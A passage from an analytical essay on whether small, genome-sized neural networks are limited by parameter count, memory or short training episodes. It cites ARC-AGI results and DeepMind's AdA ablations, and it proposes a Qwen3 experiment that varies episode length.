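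These results address part of Cotra's scepticism about such heavy reuse, because the Tiny Recursive Model has a simple design, can be trained by ordinary methods, and learned from only about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle.

However, the network solves only the kind of puzzle it trained on. Each training example includes the complete correct grid, so feedback is immediate and detailed, and training involves no long horizon. The network's working values last for only one puzzle, whereas a brain built from a compact genome keeps storing what it learns for a lifetime. The recursive models therefore support the idea that a network can do a lot with few parameters by reusing them, but they don't show whether long episodes account for most of the training compute.

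Models of genome size have also lost their advantage over large models. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that large models improved on these tests partly by training on many similar puzzles, so the scores aren't clear evidence for the benefit of size either.

### Telling the causes apart

When a model with fewer than a billion parameters fails at a long task, it might have too few parameters, too little training on long episodes, or too short a memory. Only comparisons that change one of these at a time can distinguish these causes. Several such comparisons exist, but mostly for larger models or simpler environments.

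| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier reasoning and moves | GPT-5.6 Sol's weights | 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Memory of earlier reasoning and moves | GPT-6 Astra's weights and reasoning effort | 62.7% to 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| AdA's memory, from about 80 seconds to 9 minutes | Network size | Higher scores, most of all with many attempts |
| AdA's Transformer, from 6 to 265 million parameters | Number of training steps | Higher scores, most of all with many attempts |
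| AdA's training tasks, from 200 million to 25 billion | Network size | Higher scores, with a bigger gain for the larger network |
| AdA's starting point, from scratch or by imitating a teacher | A network with 23 million parameters and the same total experience | Much higher scores after imitation |

The DeepMind experiments are especially useful because they cover the parameter range around and below genome size. They show that all of these factors matter and that they interact. A larger network benefited more from a wider set of tasks. A plain recurrent network of the same size, without the attention mechanism that lets a Transformer look back at particular moments, failed to adapt at all. In the imitation experiment, two identical networks with the same amount of experience scored very differently because one had a better start, so a poor score doesn't prove that a network is too small.

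The evidence best supports memory as the explanation for failures on new games that last minutes, at least in large models. For small language models on knowledge-heavy work, I expect parameter count to be the tighter limit, because the VibeThinker reports suggest this and more reasoning training didn't remove the gap. The genome anchor depends on a third explanation, lack of long-horizon training, which has the least direct support because none of these comparisons varied the length of training episodes while keeping everything else fixed.

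That experiment looks feasible for skills that take an hour. Alibaba's Qwen3 models would suit it because they were trained on the same text at sizes from 0.6 billion parameters upwards. Researchers could give each size the same new games as text, with full memory, to rule out perception and forgetting as causes. They could then train every model on the same total amount of play, cut into episodes of one level, one whole game, or a series of games in which early lessons help later. If parameter count is the limit, the gap between sizes should remain after training. If horizon length is the limit, the small model should learn new games faster after training on longer episodes.

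An hour of experience is 10,800 tokens. At one episode per parameter, the smallest Qwen3 model would need about 6.5 trillion tokens of play, less than a fifth of the text it was trained on. At 28 episodes per parameter, it would need about five times that text. Generating play is slower and more expensive than training on existing text, but either amount is within reach of a large developer. The same experiment with one-year episodes would take nearly 9,000 times as much experience, so nobody can use it to test long horizons, the part of the genome anchor that matters most.
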